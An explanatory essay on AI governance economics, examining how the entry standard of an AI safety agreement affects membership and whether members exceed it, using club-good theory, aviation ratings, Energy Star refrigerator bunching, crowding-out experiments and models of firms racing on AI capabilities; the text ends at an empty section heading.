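# Admission Thresholds in AI Safety Agreements and the Incentive to Exceed Them

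## What is an admission threshold, and why does its height matter?

An AI safety agreement commits states or companies to common practices for building and using AI systems, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or securing them against theft. Most such agreements need an entry standard, and most need to offer members something for meeting it. The height of the standard affects who joins and how much members do after joining.

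Civil aviation has worked this way for decades. Through its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether another country's authorities supervise its airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The FAA publishes a rating for each country, Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it does not. When Israel moved up to Category 1, its airlines could add flights to the United States and carry the flight codes of US airlines, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. Under Category 2, they could keep their existing services but not start new ones.

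After the upgrade, the Israeli authority could hire more inspectors, and there may be good domestic reasons to do so, but this would not improve its rating because Category 1 is the highest. The FAA list of 18 April 2025 gives Norway, Mexico and Morocco a 1 and Bangladesh a 2, but it does not show whether any of the first three goes far beyond the ICAO minimum. A country must continue to meet the standards to keep its rating, but the rating gives it no reason to exceed them.

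Proposals for AI have borrowed this arrangement. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that states could restrict AI imports from countries that an international body has not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. They also suggest making access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on taking part, which is plausible because a few countries hold most of the cloud industry and the chip supply chain. US export rules for chips already make access conditional, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), although the US government withdrew one such rule in May 2025. A state that passed an AI inspection and got its chips would then face the same choice as the aviation authority, whether to spend more on safety or stop there.

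### The basic terms

The admission threshold is the lowest level of safety practice at which a state or company may join an agreement and keep its benefits. For Israel, the threshold was the ICAO standard. The membership benefit is everything a member gains from belonging. In aviation, the benefit was new routes. In AI, it might be market access, chips, shared research or a better reputation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews inducements that include an international research initiative in which signatories would pool money and talent.

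Neither term covers a member's standalone level, which is the level of safety it would choose if there were no agreement. This level is rarely zero, since airlines do not want crashes and AI companies do not want thieves to copy their models. Some states might supply much safety on their own. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues raise the possibility of a "privileged group" of powers with enough resources and enough at stake to act regardless of what others do.

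Depth is how much an agreement changes what its members do, compared with what they would have done without it. Breadth is how many of the relevant states or companies belong. An agreement with a high threshold has no depth if every member already met the standard before joining.

Some agreements also have tiers, which are grades of membership with their own standards and benefits. The FAA's scheme doesn't divide the countries that pass into tiers. LEED, a certification programme for green buildings, has four, from Certified to Platinum. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, explain the grades as a way to let participants with different costs choose how much to do and get back.

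### Using one kind of good to pay for another

Economists classify goods by whether one user's consumption leaves less for others and whether non-payers can be kept out. An oil reserve is a private good because it runs down with use and its owner can keep others out. Ocean fish stocks also run down, but it is hard to keep boats away. A satellite network is a club good because it can serve many users at once and still exclude non-payers. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can be kept from benefiting and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

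A lower risk of global catastrophe from AI is a global public good, like a stable climate. If safety work in one country prevents a disaster that would have crossed borders, countries that spent nothing are just as safe. Blomquist and colleagues conclude, as is usual for public goods, that too little of the work gets done. A company pays for its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, and a state may fear that its rivals will spend the same money on more powerful systems. The classification is imperfect because governments have reasons to keep some safety techniques to themselves. For example, methods for seeing inside a model can help people supervise it, but can also help them build riskier applications. Everyone still benefits from the reduction in risk when a technique is kept secret.

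The rewards for membership are different, because their owners can withhold them. Chips are private goods, because a chip in one data centre is not available to another. A certificate is closer to a true club good, since one holder's use of it does not prevent another's. This difference matters less for the design of an agreement than the fact that outsiders can be refused both.

The theory behind this goes back to *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, in which Buchanan (1965) asked how many people should share something like a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's dues but crowds the pool, and the best size is where these two effects balance at the margin. That size is one person or family for a purely private good and has no upper limit for a purely public good, because newcomers take nothing away from others and can help pay for it. *On Membership in Clubs*, by Fraser and Hollander,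 quotes Sandler and Tschirhart's standard 1980 definition of a club as a voluntary group "deriving mutual benefit from sharing" such things as production costs or a good from which the group can exclude others.

An AI safety agreement is an unusual club by this standard. Buchanan's swimmers join to use the pool, and their dues pay for it. Potoski and Prakash study voluntary environmental programmes, which exist so that firms will produce a public good, such as cleaner air. In return, firms get to use the programme's brand, which identifies them to customers and regulators as good stewards. Cash fees are small, and most of what a firm pays is the cost of meeting the programme's standards.

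AI safety agreements have the same structure, whether their members are states or companies. Members contribute to a non-excludable benefit in order to receive an excludable one, and the admission threshold sets the minimum contribution. Golf club members do not usually pay more than their annual dues. A member of a safety agreement might exceed the threshold if the extra effort brought it some benefit, inside the agreement or outside it, and a formal model can give the exact conditions.

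### Two other things called thresholds

AI policy uses the word "threshold" in at least two other ways, and the incentives attached to them are nearly the reverse.

A computing-power threshold determines which activities a rule covers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, covers chip clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. A company might promise to strengthen security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

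Crossing either of these lines brings new duties, so a developer who dislikes them has a reason to stay just below. An admission threshold instead gives benefits to those who cross it, which creates a temptation to stop just above. A low computing-power threshold is also strict, because it covers more clusters, while a low admission threshold is lenient.

One agreement can contain all three. It might admit only states that license every cluster above a certain size and require safeguards for every model above a certain capability. Lowering the cluster size that requires a license from 1,000 chips to 16 would raise the admission threshold, because each state would have to license more clusters to qualify.

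### Low bar or high bar

The main argument for a low admission threshold is that it allows wider membership. Ho and colleagues note that governance may need to cover all countries, especially those whose firms are at the frontier, and that a club of like-minded states may find it harder to enlist others later. Outsiders can also undo some of what members achieve. Blomquist and colleagues describe "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. A programme's name may also become more valuable as membership grows. Potoski and Prakash compare it to a language, which is more useful to learn when more people speak it. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard for organisations, had about 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries by 2010.

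Defenders of a high threshold answer that the number of members is easy to count but is weak evidence of how they behave. A standard that nearly everyone already meets changes almost nothing, and Potoski and Prakash themselves observe that a programme with universal membership would barely help identify the leaders. Small groups can also move faster, and Ho and colleagues allow that a few frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first.

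An example with invented numbers shows why neither side is always right. Suppose safety is measured from 0 to 10, and the membership benefit is large enough to make a state raise its safety by three points but not by six.

| | No agreement | Threshold at 4 | Threshold at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 | 4 (joins) | 2 (stays out) |
| State B | 5 | 5 (joins) | 8 (joins) |
| State C | 9 | 9 (joins) | 9 (joins) |
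| Total | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Lowest | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The high bar gives a larger total, but the low bar gives a better worst case. Which matters more depends on how safety adds up across countries, and Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. If everyone's efforts accumulate, what matters is the total, which is one point higher here under the high bar. If one careless project can endanger the world, the weakest link matters, and the low bar looks better. If safety depends on a single technical breakthrough that others can then adopt, only the best effort matters, and neither threshold helps because the best effort, State C's, stays at 9 throughout.

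Catastrophic AI risk probably has elements of all three. The weakest-link case seems the best fit for accidents and misuse that cross borders, which favours breadth. But getting State A to level 4 reduces the danger very little if it only goes away at level 6.

Advocates of a low bar can reply that 4 is only where the agreement starts. There is some precedent for raising it later. The American forest industry tightened its Sustainable Forestry Initiative, a certification programme for companies, after environmental groups attacked it as weak, though the groups were not satisfied with the result. But Potoski and Prakash point out that a firm may refuse to join if it expects the sponsor to tighten the rules once leaving has become expensive. A demanding voting rule is one protection against this. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, requires approval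 for a change from two-thirds of the members that worked on the standard and three-quarters of all voting members. That reassures firms considering joining, but presumably also makes the standard harder to raise later.

### Failing to raise effort, and lowering it

Two complaints about low thresholds are easy to confuse. The weaker one is that a low threshold fails to raise effort. A threshold of 4 raises State A's effort from 2 to 4 but leaves that of States B and C unchanged, so the complaint applies only to members whose standalone level was already at or above the threshold.

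The example doesn't support the other complaint, that a low bar lowers effort, so State B would join at 5 and then drop to 4. State B chose 5 when there was no agreement, and its reasons for doing so remain after it joins. Its effort would fall only if the agreement weakened some of those reasons.

Potoski and Prakash discuss the view that voluntary programmes reduce the demand for regulation because the public comes to believe that somebody is dealing with the problem. A label that requires nothing leaves members' effort unchanged if nobody is impressed by it, but if legislators drop a bill because of the label, members may do less than they would have without it.

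Regulators may also scrutinise participants less. A study by Innes and Sam, cited by Potoski and Prakash, found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for firms in 33/50, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and rose by 8% for other firms. The agency had promised participants no preferential treatment. Fewer inspections mean less outside pressure, though the figures do not show that participants polluted more as a result.

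The two complaints also need different evidence. Suppose an observer finds ten states exactly at the threshold, level 4. Economists call this bunching, and it is consistent with either complaint, because the states may have climbed from 2 or come down from 5. To tell which happened, the observer needs to know the states' levels before the agreement and what similar states did over the same years without joining. The difference matters for policy because a member that came down from 5 would have been safer without the agreement, while one that merely has no reason to climb higher is no less safe for having joined and might do more if rewarded.

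## When does a member gain by doing more than the minimum?

The small model below can show when a member, either a state or a company, gains by exceeding an admission threshold. It is only an illustration, since it leaves out cheating, rivalry between members and changes over time, and nobody has measured its quantities for AI. But it has few assumptions, so it is easy to see which of them produces a given result.

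### A model with one threshold

Each potential member has a standalone level of safety, a, and chooses an actual level, s. Moving away from a in either direction costs it (s − a)²/2. A member that moves up spends more on safety than it wants to, and one that moves down gives up protection that it thought worth the money. Because the distance is squared, each further point adds more to the cost than the last. One point above a costs 0.5, two points cost 2, three cost 4.5 and four cost 8.

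Membership is worth V to anyone whose safety level, s, is at least the threshold, T. The payoff is therefore V − (s − a)²/2 if s is at least T, and −(s − a)²/2 otherwise.

If a is at or above T, the member already qualifies. Any move would only make it worse off, so it stays at a.

If a is below T, the member has two sensible options. It can stay at a and get a payoff of zero, or move up to T and get V − (T − a)²/2. Stopping partway would cost money without earning the benefit, and going past T would cost more for the same benefit. So the member moves exactly to T if (T − a)²/2 is no more than V. Otherwise, it stays out and remains at a.

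The furthest anyone will climb is therefore √(2V), or about 4.5 points when V is 10. This assumes, for simplicity, that V is the same for everyone. In practice, a state that imports all its chips would presumably value access to them more than a state that makes its own, and would climb further to get it.

Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, derive the same three groups from a more general model of pass-fail selection, with university admissions, research grants and certification in mind. Only upward moves take effort or resources in their model, but the groups are the same because candidates gain nothing by moving down.

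### Four members and three thresholds

In this example, four potential members have standalone levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 20, and V is 10. The table shows the level each member chooses under three thresholds.

| Standalone level | T = 3 | T = 6 | T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 (stays out) |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total safety | 21 | 26 | 26 |
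| Cost of the extra effort | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of benefits given out | 40 | 40 | 30 |

With the threshold at 3, the agreement gives out benefits worth 40 and adds one point of safety. Three of the four members receive the full benefit without changing what they do. The fourth gives up 0.5 to receive a benefit worth 10, and would have raised its safety by more than three further points if the threshold had required it.

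A threshold of 6 makes much better use of the same benefits, since everyone still joins and the total rises to 26. A threshold of 8 also produces 26, but the weakest member would have to give up 18 to gain 10, so it stays out and remains at 2, as it would at any threshold above about 6.5. If one careless project can endanger everyone, 6 is clearly the better choice. If the benefits are expensive to provide, 8 has some merit because it reaches the same total with a quarter less in benefits.

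Even a threshold of 6 achieves much less than personal thresholds could. If the agreement's sponsor knew each member's standalone level, it could set that member's threshold about 4.5 points above it, and the total would reach almost 38. Augias and Perez-Richet make the same comparison in their model. But sponsors rarely know what a state or company would have done on its own, and a member that expects a personal threshold has a reason to understate its standalone level.

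Nobody's effort decreases in any column of the table, and the same holds for any *T* and *V*. Going below *a* leaves a member worse off and never helps it qualify. A low threshold therefore wastes the membership benefit but doesn't reduce the leaders' effort. The model would need a further mechanism to produce that reduction, such as lighter inspections that lower *a*, or a weak rule that changes how firms divide safety work between them, as in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

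Augias and Perez-Richet prove that a single threshold is the best design available in their setting, even though it looks poor in the example. The designer in their model has one kind of prize, cannot pay candidates in money, and faces fewer and fewer candidates towards the top of the scale. A rule that gave better candidates a better chance of the prize would encourage the top candidates to improve. But it would also deny the prize to some candidates who had made the effort, and discourage weaker ones who would have improved for a guaranteed prize. Because strong candidates are scarce, these losses outweigh the gain.

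This result applies only partly to a safety agreement. In their model, the designer gets nothing from a candidate it rejects, however much the candidate has improved, just as a university gets nothing from an applicant who studied hard and went elsewhere. A state that falls short of full membership still protects its neighbours through the safety work it has done, so grading the rewards loses less than it would in their model. They also find that the best cutoff is higher than the lowest level the designer would be content to accept, because turning away some acceptable candidates leads others to improve. This finding is harder to set aside, and it counts against setting the threshold at whatever level the weakest desirable member already meets.

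### What would make a higher level pay

In the model, members get no reward for each additional point of safety above the threshold T, so a member exceeds T only if it would have done so without the agreement. To encourage members to exceed T, the agreement would have to reward those additional points.

The loss from adding that point depends on the member's standalone level. With the threshold at 6, a member with a standalone level of 2 is already spending far more than it would like, and it would lose another 4.5 by going to 7. A member with a standalone level of 4 would lose 2.5, and one with a standalone level of 6 would lose only 0.5. Members with the highest standalone levels therefore lose the least by going further, but a single low threshold gives them no reason to do so. A second tier at 7 with its own reward might, although its effects on the other members also need to be worked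 out.

In the basic model of *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024), no AI developer exceeds the minimum. A regulator allows a developer to release an AI model only if it passes a compliance threshold, and higher compliance always costs more. Developers get no value from safety except permission to release, so their standalone level is in effect zero. Each developer therefore spends exactly what it costs to pass, or submits nothing if passing would cost more than release is worth.

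Bornstein and colleagues then add a second reward, a premium such as a tax credit or faster approval. The regulator pairs the approved models at random and gives the premium to the developer of the safer one in each pair. Each developer now gains by spending somewhat more than the threshold requires, because this improves its chance of beating an unknown rival. The extra amount depends on how highly it values the premium. Bornstein and colleagues report that compliance rises by 20% and participation by 15% compared with the plain threshold. Their calculations use assumed values for release and for the premium, so these gains are not forecasts. The scheme also requires inspectors to rank any two models on a single scale of safety, which is harder than checking whether each one passes.

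### Reasons to go further without a reward

Real developers and states have reasons besides admission to be safe. If an agreement has one threshold, only these private reasons keep members above it. The main ones are liability, domestic law, customer demand and fear of their own accidents, and their strength differs between companies and states.

Fear of accidents gives an AI developer a good reason to prevent failures that are frequent, visible and easy to trace to it, but a weaker reason to prevent catastrophes. A company can lose no more than it owns, however many people it harms, so the worst outcomes count for less in its decisions than they should. A government has more at stake because it has to deal with harm to anyone in the country. For a state, fear of accidents is probably the strongest of the four reasons, and stronger for a large state than for a small one, which would suffer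 only a small part of a worldwide disaster. But a government may still discount harm to foreigners, and it may worry more about falling behind a rival than about an accident.

Liability is supposed to correct a company's incentives by making it pay for harm to others. This works only if a court can trace the harm to the developer and the developer has enough money to pay. Both conditions are plausible when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, but much less so when many people have used a model to cause damage in several countries. For states, liability is weak nearly everywhere because one country's courts can seldom hold another country's government to account without its consent.

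The best-studied reason to exceed the minimum, at least in theory, is that customers will pay more for a safer product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such an accident damages the agency's reputation or brings a penalty, so each agency has a reason to pay for safety training. The supplier does too, even if its own reputation is never at risk, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

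Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because its safety work improves the model for every agency, but it bargains with each one over fees and recovers only part of the improvement's value. Tsoy reports a similar result when the supplier is liable for accidents. An agreement among frontier AI companies would mostly cover suppliers, so customer pressure may be weakest on the companies whose behaviour the agreement is meant to change.

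Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. This seriously limits its use here, because a travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it but has little reason to pay extra for one that can't help a bioterrorist in another country. A developer may therefore have a high standalone level for preventing rude or misleading answers and a low one for preventing catastrophic misuse. The same threshold could be too low to matter for such answers but demanding for misuse.

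Customers can also reward only what they can observe. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a separate paper also called *Green Clubs*, list several private benefits that might lead firms to do more than environmental law requires. Some consumers pay more for green products, committed employees may work harder, some investors accept a lower return, and voluntary action may head off stricter rules. In their model, however, consumers cannot see how a firm produces its goods and do not believe uncertified claims, so no firm makes any effort without a certification programme. Consumers learn from certification only that a member meets the standard, so a member that went further would have no credible way to tell them.

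The same problem could arise for AI. If buyers cannot judge a developer's security, a certificate that shows only "passed" gives them no reason to prefer a developer that did twice as much as required. Published test scores might help if buyers read them. A state's nearest equivalent to customers may be the foreign governments and firms that decide whether to trust its AI exports, but their trust probably matters only to the few states that export much AI.

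Domestic law can be a company's most reliable reason to exceed the agreement's minimum, but only up to the level the law requires. If the law requires level 7 and the agreement requires 5, the company will be at 7 or above and the agreement will change nothing. Neither gives the company a reason to go beyond 7. Tsoy finds that legal minimums raise safety investment, though strict ones cut profits and may drive the supplier out of the market, much as a high admission threshold keeps members out. A state writes its own laws, so it can also change them. Those laws can hold the state to a level for a while, especially if repeal is slow or unpopular, but the US government's withdrawal of a chip export rule in May 2025 shows how quickly a government can change course.

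None of this gives a number for a, but it suggests that the private reasons are strongest for everyday failures with an identifiable victim. These agreements mainly concern rare and very large failures.

### Bunching among refrigerators

If the model is roughly right, participants should cluster at the threshold, leaving a gap just below it, and few should exceed it unless they have other reasons to. The best-documented case of such bunching in the literature on certification is in household appliances. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) studied Energy Star, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) voluntary label for energy-efficient products.

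Federal law limits how much electricity a refrigerator may use, depending on its size and design. To earn the label, a model must use a set percentage less than that limit. The figure was 10% until January 2004, then 15%, and 20% from April 2008. The EPA usually announced a change one year ahead, and models that did not meet the new requirement lost the label. For most of the programme's history, certification itself cost almost nothing, because manufacturers had to test their products anyway and could just send the EPA a list.

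Houde used Federal Trade Commission records to find the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011, and matched them with efficiency data from the EPA and the California Energy Commission. For each year, he plotted the share of models at each level of efficiency. The plots have two peaks, one at the legal minimum and one at the label's requirement. Few models exceeded the label's requirement. When that requirement went up, the second peak moved with it. Manufacturers brought out models that met the new requirement in the year it was announced, and dropped the old ones after it took effect.

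The peak's move is stronger evidence than a peak in one place would be. An engineering limit might explain a cluster at 15%, but it is hard to see why that limit would jump to 20% just as the EPA changed its rule. Differences between companies don't explain the two peaks either, since each manufacturer tended to sell both certified and uncertified models. The peak at the legal minimum also fits the point about domestic law, which seems to have kept many models at that minimum without raising them above it.

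Bunching also depended on how much the label was worth. Refrigerators could earn the label from 1997, but Houde's 2013 draft of *Bunching with the Stars* reports that the distribution of their efficiency in 1999 looked much like that of 1995. Most models were at the legal minimum and some were 5% to 20% better. Houde infers that manufacturers did not yet think consumers valued the label highly. In the model, this means V was still close to zero, so hardly any manufacturers improved their products to earn the label.

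Using prices from a large retailer, Houde concludes that by the late 2000s the label added between 1% and 6% to the price of a refrigerator. Two of the three estimates compare refrigerators that lost the label with others that didn't, first when the requirement rose in 2008 and again in 2010, when 21 models lost it because their makers had understated their electricity use. The third uses 50 pairs of refrigerators that were identical except for their electricity use, including some pairs in which only one model had the label. That modest premium was still enough to reshape the product range, presumably because meeting the requirement was also fairly cheap.

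Air conditioners bunched at the requirement as refrigerators did. Dishwashers gathered around it more loosely, and clothes washers bunched in 2005 and 2006 but then tended to exceed it. Houde suggests that manufacturers find it harder to hit an exact level for dishwashers and clothes washers because their standards combine energy and water use. Members of an AI agreement with many requirements might similarly overshoot them to leave a margin for error. That would provide some extra safety, though not because members were rewarded for it.

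The study is limited as evidence about agreements between states or companies. Its units of analysis are products, and a manufacturer can certify some refrigerators and not others, whereas a state is either a member or not. The evidence for bunching also consists of plots, with no estimate of how many product models the label moved to the threshold, which would require knowing what manufacturers would have sold without it.

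Houde has simulated the market without the label, with conflicting results. In the 2013 draft, the label saves energy because nearly all models would otherwise sit at or near the legal minimum. Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, finds the opposite. Without the label, more refrigerators would just meet the legal minimum, but a small share would go so far beyond the label's requirement that the market would be more energy-efficient overall. The main reason is that a sizeable group of consumers would still respond to information about running costs.

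The 2022 article also tests what happens when manufacturers have to pay for certification. A fee of $50 per refrigerator makes the label less attractive, which leads to more models at the legal minimum and more highly efficient ones. Average electricity use rises by about 13 kilowatt-hours a year for each refrigerator sold, so the losses from the less efficient models outweigh the gains from the more efficient ones. None of these results changes the finding that manufacturers bunched. But the 2018 simulation conflicts with the one-threshold model, in which no member lowers its effort to the threshold. In the simulation, the label changes what manufacturers can earn from a highly efficient refrigerator, while the model holds a member's private reasons fixed.

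## When does a low threshold make members do less than before?

An agreement may weaken a member's private reasons for safety, which the one-threshold model treats as fixed. It may also change behaviour before it takes effect, if a future member can influence where the threshold is set. Economists and political scientists have studied several ways these effects could lower effort, and each depends on a condition that holds for only some states and companies.

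### A common label hides the best performers

A cautious buyer might study an AI company's test results before signing a contract, and a foreign government might question the company's staff about security. Once companies can get a certificate under an agreement, both may check only whether the company has one. Treating unequal performers as equals because they carry the same label is called pooling. A company that exceeded the minimum partly for its reputation then has less reason to do so.

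The earlier example had four members with standalone levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a membership benefit of 10. Suppose reputation accounted for 3 of the leader's 8 points, and the common label removes that reputational benefit. The leader would then choose 5 for its remaining reasons.

| Standalone level | T = 3 | T = 4.5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
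| 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Total safety | 18 | 20 | 24 |
| Total if the leader keeps its reputation | 21 | 23 | 26 |

With the threshold at 3, the total is 18, compared with 20 without an agreement, because the weakest member does one point more and the leader does three points less. The total returns to 20 at a threshold of 4.5. At 6 it rises to 24, because the two weakest members gain six points between them and the threshold stops the leader from falling below 6, though the leader still does less than it did before the agreement. Even the lowest threshold makes the weakest member safer, so it may be worth having if the main danger comes from that member.

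The loss occurs only if outsiders could tell the leader apart from the others before the agreement and stop trying afterwards. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's model of green certification, consumers cannot see anything without a certificate, so a leader has no reputation to lose. That assumption may fairly describe a company's internal security, which outsiders can hardly observe, but it fits published test results less well.

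A certifier that has measured members exactly may still have good reason to publish only that they passed. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen 2014) considers a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public. Firms know their own quality, which in one example is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applying for certification has a fixed cost, and a firm gains by raising the public's estimate of its quality. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a middling firm won't apply, because its score wouldn't raise that estimate enough to cover the cost. With a cost of 0.4, only firms above 0.8 apply, and the public knows little about the rest.

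Now suppose the certifier publishes only a pass, with the pass mark at 0.5. Every firm in the upper half applies, because the public expects 0.75 from a certified firm, the average quality of those that pass, and only 0.25 from a firm without a certificate. The public's average squared error is about half what it was under exact grading. An "honors" scheme gives a plain pass to firms between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact scores to those above. In this example, it cuts the error to a quarter of its level under exact grading. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when certification is voluntary and costly, exact grading is never the most informative choice, and the best scheme is always either pass-fail or honors.

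Real labels fit this theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels they found gave fine or exact grades, presumably because a government that can compel firms to take part does not have to attract them.

Their argument is a good defence of pass-fail certificates as information, but it takes each firm's quality as given, so it leaves open whether a leader will keep up its effort once it shares a label with weaker firms. Houde's conflicting simulations of the refrigerator market without Energy Star suggest that the answer depends on how buyers use the other information they have. American refrigerators also carry a compulsory label, EnergyGuide, which gives their exact energy use, so a buyer who reads it can still reward a manufacturer for exceeding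 the Energy Star requirement. An AI agreement could likewise publish members' test results alongside the certificate. If joining is voluntary, though, this may deter the middling companies that a low threshold is supposed to attract.

### Leaders cut back when laggards contribute

A leader with no reputation at stake may still do less if it cares about the total amount of safety in the world, an effect economists call crowding out. When others supply more safety, the leader can supply less and still be better protected than before.

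Suppose a state has 10 units to divide between AI safety and everything else, and tries to maximise the product of what it has left for everything else and the world's total spending on safety. If no other state spends anything on safety, it spends 5. If an agreement then makes the other states spend a total of 2, its best choice drops to 4. The world's total rises only from 5 to 6, because the state's cut offsets half of what the others add.

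*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard theory. Suppose a government taxes people who already give to a cause and passes the money to that cause. As long as nobody's tax exceeds their original gift, they reduce their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax, and the total stays the same. If some of the tax falls on people who were giving nothing, the total must rise, even though the donors cut back. A low admission threshold is closer to the second case, because it requires extra effort only from laggards. The theory therefore predicts that leaders will do less, but it doesn't predict a lower total.

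Andreoni (1993) tested the first case with 108 economics students in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*. In groups of three, each student had seven tokens to keep or put into a common fund. A player who expected the other two to put in three tokens each would earn most by also putting in three, which paid everyone 61 cents. If all three put in six, each would earn $1.09, but each would then be tempted to put in fewer. In the taxed version, two tokens from every player went into the fund automatically, and players chose how many to add. Self-interested players should have added one, so that each still contributed three in total.

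Players played 20 rounds in groups of three, changing groups every four rounds. Including the tax, taxed players contributed 0.57 tokens more on average than untaxed ones. Since the tax was two tokens, they had cut their voluntary contributions by 1.43 tokens, or 71.5% of the tax. The figure rose to 84% in the last round with each group, when players could no longer encourage their partners to give by being generous. Andreoni took the incomplete crowding out as evidence that people get some private satisfaction from giving. He also warned that the averages might understate crowding out, because taxed players who wanted to contribute less than two tokens could not do so.

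Later experiments found more crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out when players had no say in the tax. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* describes an experiment with two tax levels and new groups in every round. Its results were consistent with complete crowding out in two of three comparisons, but not in the one closest to Andreoni's design. The effect looks much smaller outside the laboratory, at 5%, 13% and 28% in the studies of charitable giving that Andreoni cites. Perhaps donors seldom notice what the government gives, whereas Andreoni's players could see the payoffs.

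None of these experiments taxed only the low contributors, so they are indirect evidence about admission thresholds. But they suggest that people cut back substantially when they can see others' contributions and regard them as a substitute for their own. A few powerful states might meet both conditions if they now pay for safety research because nobody else will. Most companies probably would not, because a developer that trains its chatbot to avoid embarrassing mistakes gets little protection from a competitor's training.

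The effect of a low threshold also depends on how countries' safety efforts combine. If the least careful project determines the risk, a leader's extra effort achieves little while a laggard's safety level remains at 2. Raising the laggard to 6 may then give the leader a reason to do more.

### Competition can push a leader either way

Companies also consider their competitors when they choose their safety levels. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modelled two firms that choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. The more alike the products are, the harder the firms have to compete. A mild minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve its product, and the leader then improves its own to restore some of the gap, so the quality of both products rises.

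In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) models firms that choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge. This assumption might suit an industry in which a chip shortage limits sales. A mild standard reduces total welfare in this model but increases it in Ronnen's.

That result does not mean that the leader cuts its quality. In a simple version of both models, buyers' taste for quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, and quality costs a firm half its square, however much the firm sells. For each point that a mild standard adds to the weaker firm's quality, the leader still raises its own, by about 0.14 points under price competition and about 0.04 under quantity competition. The leader does less only if its effort and its competitors' are substitutes, as in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Ronnen and Valletti also assume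 that buyers can see quality and will pay for it, so their models are a poor guide to precautions against catastrophe.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two AI firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 for a pause to 1 for an all-out race. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

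The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety knowledge. Their choice depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster at which a race would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are possible outcomes.
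- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is the point at which both firms would be better off if both slowed down. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down until its rival catches up and then races. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races, although both firms would prefer that both slow down.

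The model implies a condition under which a weak agreement could make firms less careful, although it has no admission threshold. Its "safety threshold" is the state of safety knowledge, which the firms do not control. Higher risk favours pacing, because firms hold back out of fear of the disaster. Suppose the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, and modest safeguards reduce the rate of disaster from 1.2 to 0.9. Racing then becomes an equilibrium. If the rate falls to 0.4, permanent pacing is no longer possible.

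Faster progress in safety knowledge encourages pacing instead. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing is the outcome even at a fairly low hazard. So an entry standard that makes members fund safety research could encourage restraint, while one that only makes racing less dangerous could encourage racing. The latter might still be worth having if its safeguards reduced the danger by more than the extra racing increased it.

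Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret until they release them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. When the risk is in the middle range and never rises too high, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the firms, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay. An agreement that set standards only for released models would leave it unchanged. Requiring firms to disclose internal capabilities might do more to sustain restraint, even in an agreement with few other requirements.

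### Holding back before the standard exists

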